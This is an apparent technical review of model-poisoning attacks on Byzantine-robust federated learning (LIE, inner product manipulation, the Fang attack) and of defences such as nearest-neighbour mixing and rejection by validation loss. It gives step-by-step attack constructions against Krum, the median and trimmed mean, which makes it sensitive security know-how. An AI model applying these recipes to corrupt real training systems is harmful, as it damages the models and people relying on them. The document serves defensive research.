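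Under Krum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 33% when only 5% of clients were malicious. When 10% were malicious, the attack did serious damage under all the robust rules tested. The paper also describes a backdoor version of the attack, which trains the malicious update on examples with the attacker's chosen labels and then clips every parameter to within zσ of the mean.

One NeurIPS reviewer called these experiments "oversimplified", with small datasets and a single fixed arrangement of clients. The CIFAR-10 model is also weak, reaching 59.6% accuracy without any attack. But the comparison between the rules has a clear explanation, and these limitations don't easily account for a robust rule doing worse than no rule.

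### How well hidden is the shift?

"A Little Is Enough" claims that existing defences do not detect the attack. The paper acknowledges that a server would certainly notice the loss of accuracy, so the claim concerns only the individual updates. It also assumes that z stays within the range the formula allows, but the experiments used values outside that range.

For 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, s is 26 − 12 = 14. The preprint's formula gives φ(z) < 37/51, or z ≈ 0.60, and the corrected one gives 25/39, or z ≈ 0.36. The MNIST experiment used z = 1.5. With ten malicious clients, the formulas give 0.48 and 0.28, and the CIFAR-10 experiment used 1. The paper presents 1.5 as a cautious choice that leaves a margin below 1.75, but 1.75 comes from the example with 24 malicious clients. With 12, the limit on z is much lower because the attacker needs the support of 14 honest clients instead of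 two. With one malicious client in 51, the corrected formula gives z = 0, so the attacker should send the honest average.

The choice of z = 1.5 is easier to justify for the attack on Bulyan. If all 12 malicious updates are among the 27 that Bulyan selects, applying the preprint's formula to those 27 gives z = 1.45, and the corrected formula gives 1.11. For Krum, the distance-based estimate gives a limit of about 1.36 with 12 malicious clients. A shift of 1.5σ should therefore have been slightly too large, yet the paper reports that Krum selected the malicious update. The estimate assumes that all honest updates are equally noisy and that all parameters are independent, which was evidently not true of the real updates.

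Trimmed mean limited the attack more. It averages the 27 values nearest the median, and if honest values are normally distributed, a value at 1.5σ is about at the edge of that group. On average, only about two of the 12 malicious values would be included. The aggregate would still move by about 0.36σ, mostly because the displaced median makes the server drop low honest values, but a plain average would move by nearly the same amount. Malicious values at 0.6σ would almost all have stayed in the average and moved it further, by about 0.46σ. The z used on MNIST was therefore probably too large for this rule, and a smaller one might have made trimmed mean perform worse.

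The formula is a poor guide to the most damaging shift because it requires the malicious value to be the median, although the rule also accepts values on either side of it. *FedSECA* (2024) found the z computed from client counts ineffective in a cross-silo setting and instead chose a value slightly above 1, based on the damage it did to an undefended server. The formula also keeps z fixed in every round, regardless of how training is going. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later did more damage with attacks that search for a new scale in each round.

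A malicious update that stays within the normal range in every coordinate can still be detected by looking at all the coordinates together. An honest update is above average in some parameters and below it in others, so its deviation in standard deviations, averaged over a million independent parameters, would be within a few thousandths of zero. For a malicious update, the same average is z. No rule tested in the paper uses this average, but a server could compute it easily. The server could also notice that 12 clients had sent exactly the same vector, although the attacker can avoid this by adding a little noise.

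SignGuard, a defence by Xu and colleagues, exploits the first of these weaknesses. The server discards updates whose length is far from the median, then calculates the proportions of positive, negative and zero entries in each of the others. It groups the updates by these proportions and keeps the largest group. Subtracting zσ from every parameter turns many positive entries negative, so LIE updates tend to form a group of their own. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose the sign of each parameter's shift at random at the start and use the same signs in every round. The distances would stay the same and the shifts would still accumulate, but the proportions of signs would look more normal.

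### When honest clients agree

LIE's shift, zσ, is proportional to the standard deviation σ of the honest clients' updates, so it is too small to matter when those updates are close together. *A Little Is Enough* says in the abstract of its conference version that the attack works when the variance between honest updates is high enough, and claims that this is the case even on MNIST.

This led one NeurIPS reviewer to ask, as devil's advocate, whether the paper was stating a tautology by showing that the defences fail outside their own working assumptions. With 12 malicious clients among 51, Blanchard and colleagues' theorem for Krum requires the true gradient to be about 23.5 times as long as σ√d. LIE reverses parameters in which the gradient is smaller than zσ, and if that is true of most parameters, the gradient is no longer than about zσ√d. The attack therefore operates more than an order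 of magnitude outside the theorem's conditions. NeurIPS's final decision called the attack strong and effective in many settings, but urged the authors to make clear that the rules might still be robust in the settings they were proposed for.

The objection is fair to the theorems, but it offers little reassurance to anyone running a server. Ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 already failed to meet the theorems' conditions, even with iid data. Before 2019, one could assume that practical systems would roughly meet them. LIE showed that when they don't, an attacker with a fifth of the clients and no view of the others can do concrete damage.

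Another reviewer pointed to DRACO, a defence that makes no assumption about how much honest updates vary. It has several machines compute the same gradients, so the server can compare the results and correct wrong ones. This suits a data centre, where the operator can give several machines the same examples. In federated learning, clients would have to share their data, which federated learning is designed to avoid. The other remedy is to reduce the variation among honest updates, which larger batches can do. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) and *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* instead propose having clients use momentum, which averages each client's gradients over many rounds.

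## Inner product manipulation: small updates that point backwards

LIE shifts each parameter without regard to the direction of training, so some of its shifts move the model the right way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced an attack that avoids this problem. The malicious clients send the average of the honest clients' updates with the sign flipped and often scaled down. Later papers call this attack inner product manipulation (IPM) or Fall of Empires (FOE). It targets Krum and the coordinate-wise median.

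### Close to the gradient, but uphill

Let g be the true gradient, F the server's aggregate and r the learning rate. The server moves the model by −rF, and for a small r the loss changes by about

−r⟨g, F⟩

where ⟨g, F⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Xie and colleagues therefore call a rule tolerant only if ⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0 whatever the malicious clients send, where E F is the expected aggregate. They argue that most robustness proofs limit only the distance between F and the honest average, and that this is not enough.

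Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the loss ½(x² + y²), whose gradient is (x, y). The learning rate is 0.5, and an attacker can always add an error of (−0.2, 0.1) to the aggregate.

- At (3, 0) the gradient is (3, 0) and the aggregate is (2.8, 0.1). The inner product is 8.4, and the loss falls from 4.5 to 1.28.
- At (0.1, 0) the gradient is (0.1, 0) and the aggregate is (−0.1, 0.1). The inner product is −0.01, and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.0125.

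The error has a length of 0.22 in both cases. An error can reverse the inner product only if it is longer than the gradient, so a fixed distance bound protects the model early in training but not later, once the gradient has become shorter than the bound.

Krum's theorem is a partial exception to the criticism, since it guarantees a positive inner product as long as the gradient is much larger than the noise. Xie and colleagues reply that this condition must eventually fail as training converges. They don't claim any earlier theorem is wrong.

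### Sending −ε times the average

All m malicious clients send

u = −εḡ

where ḡ is the average honest update and ε is a positive number. In the general form u = ḡ + γp, the direction p is −ḡ and the scale γ is 1 + ε. (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later used this direction, at unit length, as one of three.)

Against plain averaging, a small ε does little harm. The n − m honest updates add up to (n − m)ḡ and the malicious ones to −mεḡ, so the mean is

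F = ((n − m − mε) / n) · ḡ

The mean points backwards only if ε > (n − m)/m. With 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, the threshold is 1.27. At ε = 0.1 the mean still points the right way and has 52% of ḡ's length, so training slows but continues. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) derives the same threshold and notes that an attack too weak to reverse the mean can still reverse the output of several robust rules.

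Krum is one of them, because it doesn't average the malicious update with honest ones. If it selects u, the aggregate is −εḡ, which points backwards for every positive ε. A small ε helps the attacker because it keeps u close to the honest updates. Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. Each malicious value has two identical copies among its neighbours, so its score is only 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1. The plain mean of the nine numbers is 0.111, which has the right sign.

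The estimate from the one-coordinate attack also applies here, with (1 + ε)‖ḡ‖ as the distance between u and the honest average. Krum selects u as long as

(1 + ε)‖ḡ‖ < σ√d · √( (n − 3) / (n − 2m − 1) )

With 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, the right-hand side is 3.3σ√d. For ε = 0.1, Krum's output points backwards whenever the average update is shorter than about 3.0σ√d, so the attack can work before the end of training. For ε = 10, the limit is 0.30σ√d. This is only slightly above 0.27σ√d, the length that noise alone gives an average of 14 honest updates, so Krum should almost always reject u.

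### The two theorems

For Krum, Xie and colleagues take the worst case it allows, n − 2m = 3, and assume the following:

1. All honest updates have the same expected value g.
2. Every honest update lies within ‖ḡ‖ of the average ḡ.
3. Any two honest updates are at least β apart, and ε‖ḡ‖ ≤ β.
4. The number of honest clients satisfies n − m > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then returns −εḡ, and the expected inner product is negative. In the proof, a malicious update's neighbours are m − 1 copies at distance zero and two honest updates, each at most (2 + ε)‖ḡ‖ away, so its score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖ḡ‖². An honest update has n − m − 2 neighbours, none nearer than ε‖ḡ‖, so its score is at least (n − m − 2)ε²‖ḡ‖². The fourth condition makes this lower bound larger than the malicious update's upper bound.

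When ε is small, that condition requires many honest clients: more than 884 at ε = 0.1, more than 52 at 0.5 and more than 20 at 1. The second and third conditions limit ε to at most 2, because two updates within ‖ḡ‖ of the average are at most 2‖ḡ‖ apart. The paper's experiments had 14 honest clients and used ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, none of which meets the conditions. The theorem proves that Krum can be reversed in principle, but it does not explain these experiments, which the distance estimate above explains better.

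The theorem for the median takes n − 2m = 1. If each coordinate of an honest update has a standard deviation of at least σ, and every coordinate of the gradient satisfies

|gⱼ| < σ / √(n − m − 1)

then some set of malicious updates makes the expected inner product negative. The attacker puts all its values beyond the honest ones, on the side away from the gradient's sign. With 12 malicious and 13 honest values, the median is then the most extreme honest value on that side. If the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the malicious ones −4 and −2, the median is −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.1.

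As stated, this condition is not quite sufficient. Suppose each honest client sends 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation about 0.1, so the condition holds for 13 honest clients, where the limit is 0.029. But 12 malicious clients can't make the median negative, because no honest value is negative. The proof's bound applies to the spread of the values actually received, which is usually zero for such lopsided data. For normally distributed noise, the theorem's limit is too low. The smallest of 13 normal values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attacker can reverse coordinates with gradients up to 1.67σ, almost six times the limit of 0.29σ.

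### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10, using 25 clients, batches of 50 images and iid data. After training had made some progress, they replaced a random subset of the updates in every round. They averaged the results over ten runs and report accuracy as curves, without giving the values in the text.

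| Rule | Malicious clients | ε | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 of 25 | 10 and 0.1 | Training fails |
| Median | 12 of 25 | 0 | Training stalls |
| Median | 12 of 25 | −10 | The median withstands the attack |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | Training fails |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | 10 | Krum withstands the attack |

The result for ε = 0 surprised Xie and colleagues, who suggest that a small ε increases the variance of training. A simpler explanation is that when 12 of 25 clients send zero, the median is zero in every coordinate where the honest values have both signs. With noisy gradients that is most coordinates, so the server hardly moves the model. For the same reason, the median at ε = 0.1 is mostly the malicious value, −0.1ḡ, so the attacker doesn't need the extreme values that the theorem describes.

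The original tests of these rules missed the weakness. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but they scaled it to a large length, which corresponds to a large ε, and Krum rejects such updates. Yin and colleagues tested the median with relabelled digits. Xie and colleagues think that such data produce values on both sides of the honest ones, whereas an effective attack puts them all on one side.

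The experiments test only malicious shares of 48% and 44%, close to the maximum each rule permits, and don't test plain averaging under attack. With ten malicious clients among 50, the estimate for Krum at ε = 0.1 falls from 3.0σ√d to 1.16σ√d, so the attack would start to work later in training.

### What the attacker must know

Xie and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker who reads every honest update. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) also lets malicious clients observe all messages between the server and the honest clients. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) rule out such access in the threat model of *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*.

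With iid data, an attacker loses little by using only its own clients' updates. The average of 11 honest updates computed on malicious clients differs from the true gradient by noise of about 0.30σ√d, compared with 0.27σ√d for the average of the 14 honest clients' updates. The attacker also doesn't need to know which of the two rules the server uses, since ε = 0.1 defeated both.

### Choosing ε

Later papers have tested very different attacks under the name IPM, and an aggregation rule that withstands the attack at one value of ε may fail at another. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* uses ε = 0.1 with 11 malicious clients among 25. So does *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, which writes the update as (1 − ζ)ḡ with ζ = 1.1. *FedSECA* sets ε slightly above 1.3. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in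 Federated Learning* tries 0.5 and 100, and at ε = 100 a single malicious client among 100 reverses the plain mean. The software library described in *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 2 by default, according to its documentation page *Inner Product Manipulation (IPM)*, which reverses the mean once more than a third of clients are malicious.

A fixed ε also makes the attack weaker than it could be. At ε = 0.1, even a server that always accepts u moves backwards at only a tenth of the normal speed. An attacker who knows the rule and the honest updates can instead run the rule locally with different values of ε, as in the one-coordinate attack, and keep the value that puts the rule's output farthest from ḡ.

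*Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* tunes its attack by this distance, and *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, also uses an optimised version. Against Krum, the search finds the largest ε that Krum still accepts. With 11 malicious clients among 25 and an average update of length σ√d, this ε is about 2.3, which makes the backward step 23 times as long as at ε = 0.1. The best ε grows as the gradient shrinks.

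*Fixing by Mixing* tested the tuned attack on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and extremely non-iid data. Plain averaging without malicious clients reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy in 800 rounds, averaged over five runs. In sign flipping, the attacker reverses an update without tuning its length.

| Rule | Tuned LIE | Tuned IPM | Sign flipping | Tuned IPM, with mixing |
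|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 10.3% | 51.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 68.7% | 19.5% | 28.0% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 70.0% | 27.5% | 79.9% |

Krum does no better than random guessing among ten digits. The non-iid data can't be the only cause, because Krum reached 86.8% accuracy under a different attack in which malicious clients imitate an honest one. The attack's effect on the median is less clear, because the median did not exceed 69% under any of the five attacks tested.

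For trimmed mean, the untuned attack did far more damage than the tuned one. The tuned attack searches for the greatest distance, which Xie and colleagues considered a poor guide to harm. Against Krum, distance and harm increase together as the reversed update gets longer. But the output of a coordinate-wise rule such as trimmed mean can move far in parameters where the gradient is almost zero, which adds distance but barely changes the inner product. An attacker with full knowledge could instead search for the most negative inner product.

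### Can a rule guarantee the right direction?

Xie and colleagues hoped that their definition would lead to better defences, but it is both too weak and too strong for that. A rule that always returns zero satisfies it without training anything, and a rule that does train can't satisfy it in every case. For example, say five clients send −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and two of them are malicious. The honest average is −2/3 if the malicious clients sent the 1s, and 2/3 if they sent the −1s. The server sees the same five numbers either way, so any nonzero result could point in the opposite direction to the honest average.

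Distance bounds are still useful if they shrink as honest clients agree more closely. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that when clients compute gradients on all their data, training with a rule of coefficient κ eventually reaches a point where the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG². Here G² is a limit on how much the honest clients' gradients vary. An attacker can reverse the update's direction only in the region where the gradient is within this bound. For a neural network, however, that region may include very poor models, so its size matters.

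Nearest-neighbour mixing, the defence in that paper, is meant to reduce κ. Before applying its usual rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − m updates nearest to it, including itself. This brings the honest updates closer together and leaves less room for a reversed update. The new coefficient is at most 8m(κ + 1)/(n − m), which can be lower than κ only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious. Nearly one client in four was malicious in the MNIST test, so the theorem guaranteed no improvement there, but mixing still raised Krum's accuracy under the tuned attack by 60 points.

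## Directed deviation: local model poisoning fitted to Krum and trimmed mean

Inner product manipulation sends the same reversed average whether the server uses Krum or the median. Fang and colleagues, working on the problem at the same time, designed a separate attack for each kind of rule. Their paper, published at USENIX Security in August 2020, gives an approximate solution for Krum and an exact one for trimmed mean. It also uses the trimmed mean solution against the median. Later papers call either version the Fang attack.

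### Counting only backward movement

The clients here send whole retrained models. Let w_Re be the global model they received at the start of the round, w the model the server would compute next if nobody cheated, and w′ the model it computes under attack. For each parameter j, sⱼ is +1 if the parameter would rise in this round without the attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker's problem is

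maximise sᵀ(w − w′)

where w = F(w₁, …, wₙ) and w′ = F(w₁′, …, wₘ′, wₘ₊₁, …, wₙ)

Suppose a parameter starts the round at 0.50 and honest training would raise it to 0.60. An attack that leaves it at 0.45 adds 0.15 to the sum, while one that pushes it up to 0.75 subtracts 0.15, because the parameter has moved further in the direction honest training would have taken it.

Fang and colleagues also tried an undirected goal, which sums the absolute differences |wⱼ − wⱼ′| and so counts both cases as 0.15. They compared the directed and undirected goals on MNIST, using logistic regression and an attacker with full knowledge. The numbers are error rates, the share of test images the model misclassifies.

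| Rule | No attack | Undirected goal | Directed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The undirected attack failed against trimmed mean and the median, and the error fell slightly. It pushes each parameter in whichever direction allows the larger displacement, which depends on the side where the honest values are more spread out. Many of those pushes presumably matched the direction training was already taking, and pushes that change direction also tend to cancel over many rounds.

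Krum is different because it uses one client's model as the global model. If it picks a malicious model, the honest clients' training from that round is lost, regardless of the direction in which the malicious model deviates. The undirected attack on Krum lowers every parameter by the same amount, and it did slightly more damage than the directed attack.

### Getting a crafted model past Krum

Even with the objective settled, the attacker has m models of d parameters each to choose, and Krum's choice among them is highly nonlinear. Fang and colleagues make two simplifications. They restrict the model that Krum is supposed to pick to

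w₁′ = w_Re − λs

with λ > 0, and they let the other m − 1 malicious clients send copies of it. As in the one-coordinate attack, the copies support one another, and only n − 2m − 1 honest models count towards the score of w₁′. Since sᵀs = d, the objective becomes a constant plus λd, and the attacker only has to find the largest λ that Krum accepts.

In tests, the attack was less effective when it subtracted λs from the model that Krum would have picked without the attack, instead of from w_Re. This is probably because that model still contains a round of honest training, so a parameter moves backwards only where λ is larger than the honest change. If the attacker starts from w_Re, every parameter moves backwards for any positive λ.

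To know where to begin the search, the attacker needs an upper bound on λ. Let S be the lowest score of any honest model, computed among honest models alone, and let R be the largest distance between an honest model and w_Re. The crafted model lies λ√d from w_Re, so by the triangle inequality it is at least λ√d − R from every honest model. If Krum picks it, its score can't exceed S, which gives

λ ≤ √( S / ((n − 2m − 1)d) ) + R/√d

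The full-knowledge attack then runs as follows:

1. Set λ to the upper bound.
2. Run Krum at home on m copies of w_Re − λs and the honest models.
3. If Krum picks an honest model, halve λ and try again. Give up if λ falls below 0.00001.
4. Once Krum picks a crafted model, keep one copy and replace the others with random vectors within a distance ε of it.

The last step, which used ε = 0.01 in the experiments, keeps the server from receiving 20 identical models, which it could notice. The attack worked for a wide range of ε and worked best when ε was small.

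Halving λ is a coarse way to search. If the honest changes are mostly noise, with standard deviation σ in each parameter, the distance estimate from the one-coordinate attack implies that Krum accepts λ up to about 1.28σ when 20 of 100 clients are malicious. The upper bound is about 2.63σ, so the attacker tries 2.63σ, then 1.31σ, then 0.66σ, and stops at about half the largest value Krum would accept. Later attacks search more finely. By the same estimate, the attack has no solution if the average honest change is longer than 1.28σ√d, because even the unchanged model w_Re is then too far from the honest models for Krum to pick it.

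An attacker with partial knowledge averages the honest models of its own m clients and takes the signs from that average. It then treats those m models as the benign ones, runs Krum on them and one crafted model, and looks for the largest λ at which Krum selects the crafted model. If no λ works, it adds copies of the crafted model one at a time until Krum selects one. Wrong signs should weaken this attack only a little, because even the undirected attack ruined the model under Krum.

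### Making trimmed mean drop the wrong values

For trimmed mean the attacker can solve the problem exactly, one parameter at a time. Suppose four benign clients want to change a parameter by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and the server drops one value from each end. The honest average is 1.0, so the attacker wants a lower result. If it sends 0.7, the server drops 0.7 and 1.2 and averages the rest:

(0.8 + 0.9 + 1.1) / 3 = 0.933

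If it sends −1000, the server drops −1000 and 1.2, and the result is again 0.933.

No other value lowers the trimmed mean further. Lowering an input can never raise the trimmed mean, so the attacker should go at least as low as the lowest benign value. Going lower still changes nothing, because the server already trims the malicious values from the low end and honest values from the high end. The same argument holds for the median and, with the directions reversed, for parameters that honest training would lower.

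The sum sᵀ(w − w′) gives every parameter the same weight, however small its honest change, whereas the inner product in Xie and colleagues' theory weights each parameter by the size of its gradient. This difference matters for Krum, which constrains all parameters together through a single distance, so the attacker has to trade changes in one against changes in another. Under trimmed mean and the median, each parameter has its own limit, so pushing every parameter to its limit is the best attack by either measure.

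In the example, the parameter still rises, but more slowly. Reversing its direction would take more disagreement among honest clients. If 80 honest values are normally distributed and 20 malicious ones lie below them all, trimmed mean averages the lowest 60 honest values, and the result is about 0.42σ below the honest average. The median is about 0.32σ below it. The attack therefore reverses only the parameters whose average change is smaller than this shift, and slows the others.

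Although any extreme value works, Fang and colleagues keep the malicious values close to the benign ones to avoid standing out. With full knowledge, and for a parameter that would fall without the attack, each malicious client picks a random number between the benign maximum and twice that maximum, or half of it if the maximum is negative. Because the clients send whole models, this interval can be much wider than the benign range. If the benign values of a parameter run from 0.499 to 0.501, the malicious ones can be as high as 1.002, which exceeds the benign maximum by about 250 times the width of the benign range. The extra distance doesn't change the trimmed mean or the median, but a server that looked for outliers would see these values.

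In the partial-knowledge version, the attacker computes the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each parameter over its own clients' honest models. If it expects the parameter to fall, it draws its values from between μⱼ + 3σⱼ and μⱼ + 4σⱼ. If it expects a rise, it draws them from between μⱼ − 4σⱼ and μⱼ − 3σⱼ. If the parameter is normally distributed, a value three standard deviations from the mean lies beyond all 80 benign values with probability 0.898, and one four standard deviations away with probability 0.998.

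The attacker is limited mainly by how well it guesses the sign of each parameter's honest update. In the MNIST network under trimmed mean, it guessed 76% of the signs correctly with 100 clients and 72% with 50. Each wrong guess pushes a parameter in the direction honest training would have moved it. The wrong guesses probably fall mostly on parameters where honest clients barely agree on the sign, which are the ones a shift of 0.42σ could have reversed.

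### Error rates on four datasets

The default set-up had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in every round, and each reported error rate is the average of 50 trials. To make the data non-iid, Fang and colleagues divided the clients into as many groups as there were classes and sent each training example to the group for its class with probability 0.5, a parameter they call the degree of non-iid. Each client took one step of stochastic gradient descent per round. They also gave the server the true number of malicious clients for setting its aggregation rule, which favours the defence.

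They compared the attack with two cheap ones. In the Gaussian attack, each malicious client draws every parameter from a normal distribution fitted to all the clients' honest models. In label flipping, it trains on reversed labels, as in the digit experiment by Yin and colleagues. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the error rates were:

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
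| None | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Label flipping | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Directed deviation, partial knowledge | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Directed deviation, full knowledge | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The attack impact on Krum was 64 points under partial knowledge and 66 under full knowledge, compared with 8 and 17 for trimmed mean and 22 and 26 for the median. Even without an attack, Krum's error on this task was seven points higher than plain averaging's 0.04, so a server using Krum lost accuracy and was still not protected.

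The median's reported errors come from the model at the end of training, but a server with test data could instead keep the best model from any round. When Fang and colleagues allowed this, the median's error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 under the partial-knowledge attack, and under label flipping it was 0.06, the same as without an attack. Much of the damage to the median must therefore have occurred late in training or been temporary. Krum gained little, with errors of 0.69 and 0.70, and trimmed mean had errors of 0.12 and 0.18. A server can't easily detect the attack during training, because the training error keeps falling until the model converges.

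The other experiments covered logistic regression on MNIST and three more datasets: Fashion-MNIST (ten classes of clothing images), CH-MNIST (eight classes of tissue images from colorectal cancer patients) and the Wisconsin breast cancer data (two classes, with 30 measurements per case). Each cell gives the error with no attack, with a partial-knowledge attack and with a full-knowledge attack.

| Task | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
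|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 0.16 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST, network | 0.29 / 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Breast cancer, network | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.17 / 0.18 |

On Fashion-MNIST, Krum did no better than guessing. For logistic regression, the attack raised trimmed mean's error from 0.12 to 0.52, even though the aggregation rules have guarantees on the error itself for this kind of model.

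CH-MNIST looks like the worst case for trimmed mean and the median. Fang and colleagues suggest that the error may depend on the dimension of the data, because CH-MNIST images have 4,096 pixels and MNIST images have 784. But CH-MNIST also has only 4,000 training images, or 40 per client, and the experiments on it used a different network. Trimmed mean was already fragile on this task, since label flipping alone raised its error from 0.17 to 0.37.

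Most of the experiments that varied the settings used logistic regression on MNIST. The attacks noticeably raised error once more than about 10–15% of the clients were malicious. More local training per round made honest models more similar and weakened the attack, but with ten local steps instead of one, the attack still raised error under the median by more than 30%. Errors under trimmed mean and the median rose as the data became more non-iid, both with and without the attack, while Krum's fluctuated.

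Trimming more values also helped the server. With 40 cuts at each end instead of 20, the server also drops the 20 lowest honest values, which shrinks the displacement under normal noise from 0.42σ to 0.32σ. This explains the improvement better than Fang and colleagues' explanation that the server becomes more likely to trim the malicious values, since with 20 cuts it should already trim nearly all of them. Trimming more does slightly raise the error when nobody attacks.

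They also tested whether direct manipulation was necessary by comparing it with back-gradient optimization, the strongest untargeted data poisoning attack of the time. This method searches for training examples that raise the final model's error. Generating 240 poisoned examples for a training set of 6,000 took ten days on a graphics processor. These examples raised the error of a centrally trained model from 0.10 to 0.16. When they were spread over the malicious clients in federated learning, they raised the error under trimmed mean from 0.12 to 0.13, while the partial-knowledge model poisoning attack raised it to 0.27.

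In federated online learning to rank, where clients train a search engine's ranking, Wang also found the attack stronger than data poisoning under the same robust rule. Full knowledge helped the attacker when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, but much less at 30% or 40%, presumably because an attacker with that many clients can estimate the honest average well from them.

### Weaker results in later tests

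Shejwalkar and Houmansadr repeated the attack on iid data with 20% malicious clients and found it much less effective. On MNIST with full knowledge, the attack impact was 20.5 points against Krum, 1.8 against trimmed mean and 1.7 against the median. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the figures were 21.8, 15.8 and 12.9. They conclude that the attack suits the artificial non-iid data of the original experiments but performs poorly on iid data and on real, very uneven data.

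Part of the difference comes from how they measured it. They count the best model from the whole run, which in the original MNIST network experiment cut the accuracy loss under trimmed mean from 17 points to 12. They also describe the Krum attack as starting from the average of the honest updates. Fang and colleagues start from the received model and had found that a similar change of starting point weakens the attack, so the Krum result may understate the original attack's strength. Neither point explains a drop to 1.8 for trimmed mean, where the obvious cause is greater agreement among iid clients.

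The length of training seems to matter too. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) ran the trimmed-mean attack on MNIST with 1,200 genuine clients, 240 fake ones, and data as non-iid as in the original. The attacker could see the genuine clients' models in every round. For nearly 1,000 rounds at the start, only about 10% of the malicious update's signs changed from one round to the next, and the model's error was large. In the last 1,500 rounds or so, more than 40% of the signs changed each round, so the malicious updates cancelled one another and the final model was accurate.

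Always opposing honest training has a drawback late in a run, when the average honest change of many parameters is mostly noise. Its sign keeps changing, and the attack's sign changes with it. LIE avoids this problem by shifting every parameter the same way in every round. The original experiments stopped after 2,000 rounds for networks and 500 for logistic regression, whereas the 2025 test allowed 6,000. Some of the errors measured in 2020 might have shrunk with more training.

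### Guessing the rule wrong

An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule can assume one. Fang and colleagues tried this on MNIST with logistic regression and partial knowledge, in a separate set of runs from those above:

| Attack designed for | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

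"Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning" says that the Krum attack transfers well, but the attack raised the error rate by only three percentage points for trimmed mean and five for the median. The trimmed-mean attack had no effect on Krum because its values lie at least three standard deviations out in every parameter. This puts the whole model at least 3σ√d from the honest average, beyond Krum's limit of about 1.28σ√d. The trimmed-mean attack does work against the median, but this is hardly transfer, since the paper uses the same attack for both rules.

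Bulyan is the exception, as the Krum attack raised its error from 0.14 to 0.36 with partial knowledge and 0.38 with full knowledge. As with LIE, Bulyan's Krum stage can raise the malicious share, here from 20 of 100 models to 20 of 60. The second stage then has to separate the malicious values from nearly identical honest ones.

*FedGraM* (2025) takes the more generous view that attacks made for one rule carry over to others with minimal loss, and it uses the trimmed-mean version throughout. The zero for Krum in the table suggests that this version is a weak test of a defence that compares whole models by distance.

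Other recent papers choose differently among the versions of the attack. *XFED* uses the Krum version against Multi-Krum and the trimmed-mean version against trimmed mean, the median and plain averaging. It doesn't run the Fang attack against other defences because no version exists for them. Two benchmarks, *SoK* (2025) and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), present the Krum version. In the latter, an attacker who doesn't know the real aggregation rule assumes one at random. A defence that withstands "the Fang attack" in one of these papers may not have been tested against the version used in another.

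### Rejecting clients by error or by loss

Fang and colleagues also adapted two data poisoning defences for use against model poisoning. Both require the server to hold a small validation set. For each client, the server computes one aggregate with that client's model and one without it, then compares them on the validation set. Error-rate-based rejection removes the m clients whose inclusion raises the error most. Loss-function-based rejection does the same with the loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in each answer. The union of the two removes every client that either would remove. The server then applies its robust rule to the remaining models.

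They tested the defences with a validation set of 100 images, using MNIST, logistic regression and the partial-knowledge attack designed for each rule:

| Rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | By error | By loss | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

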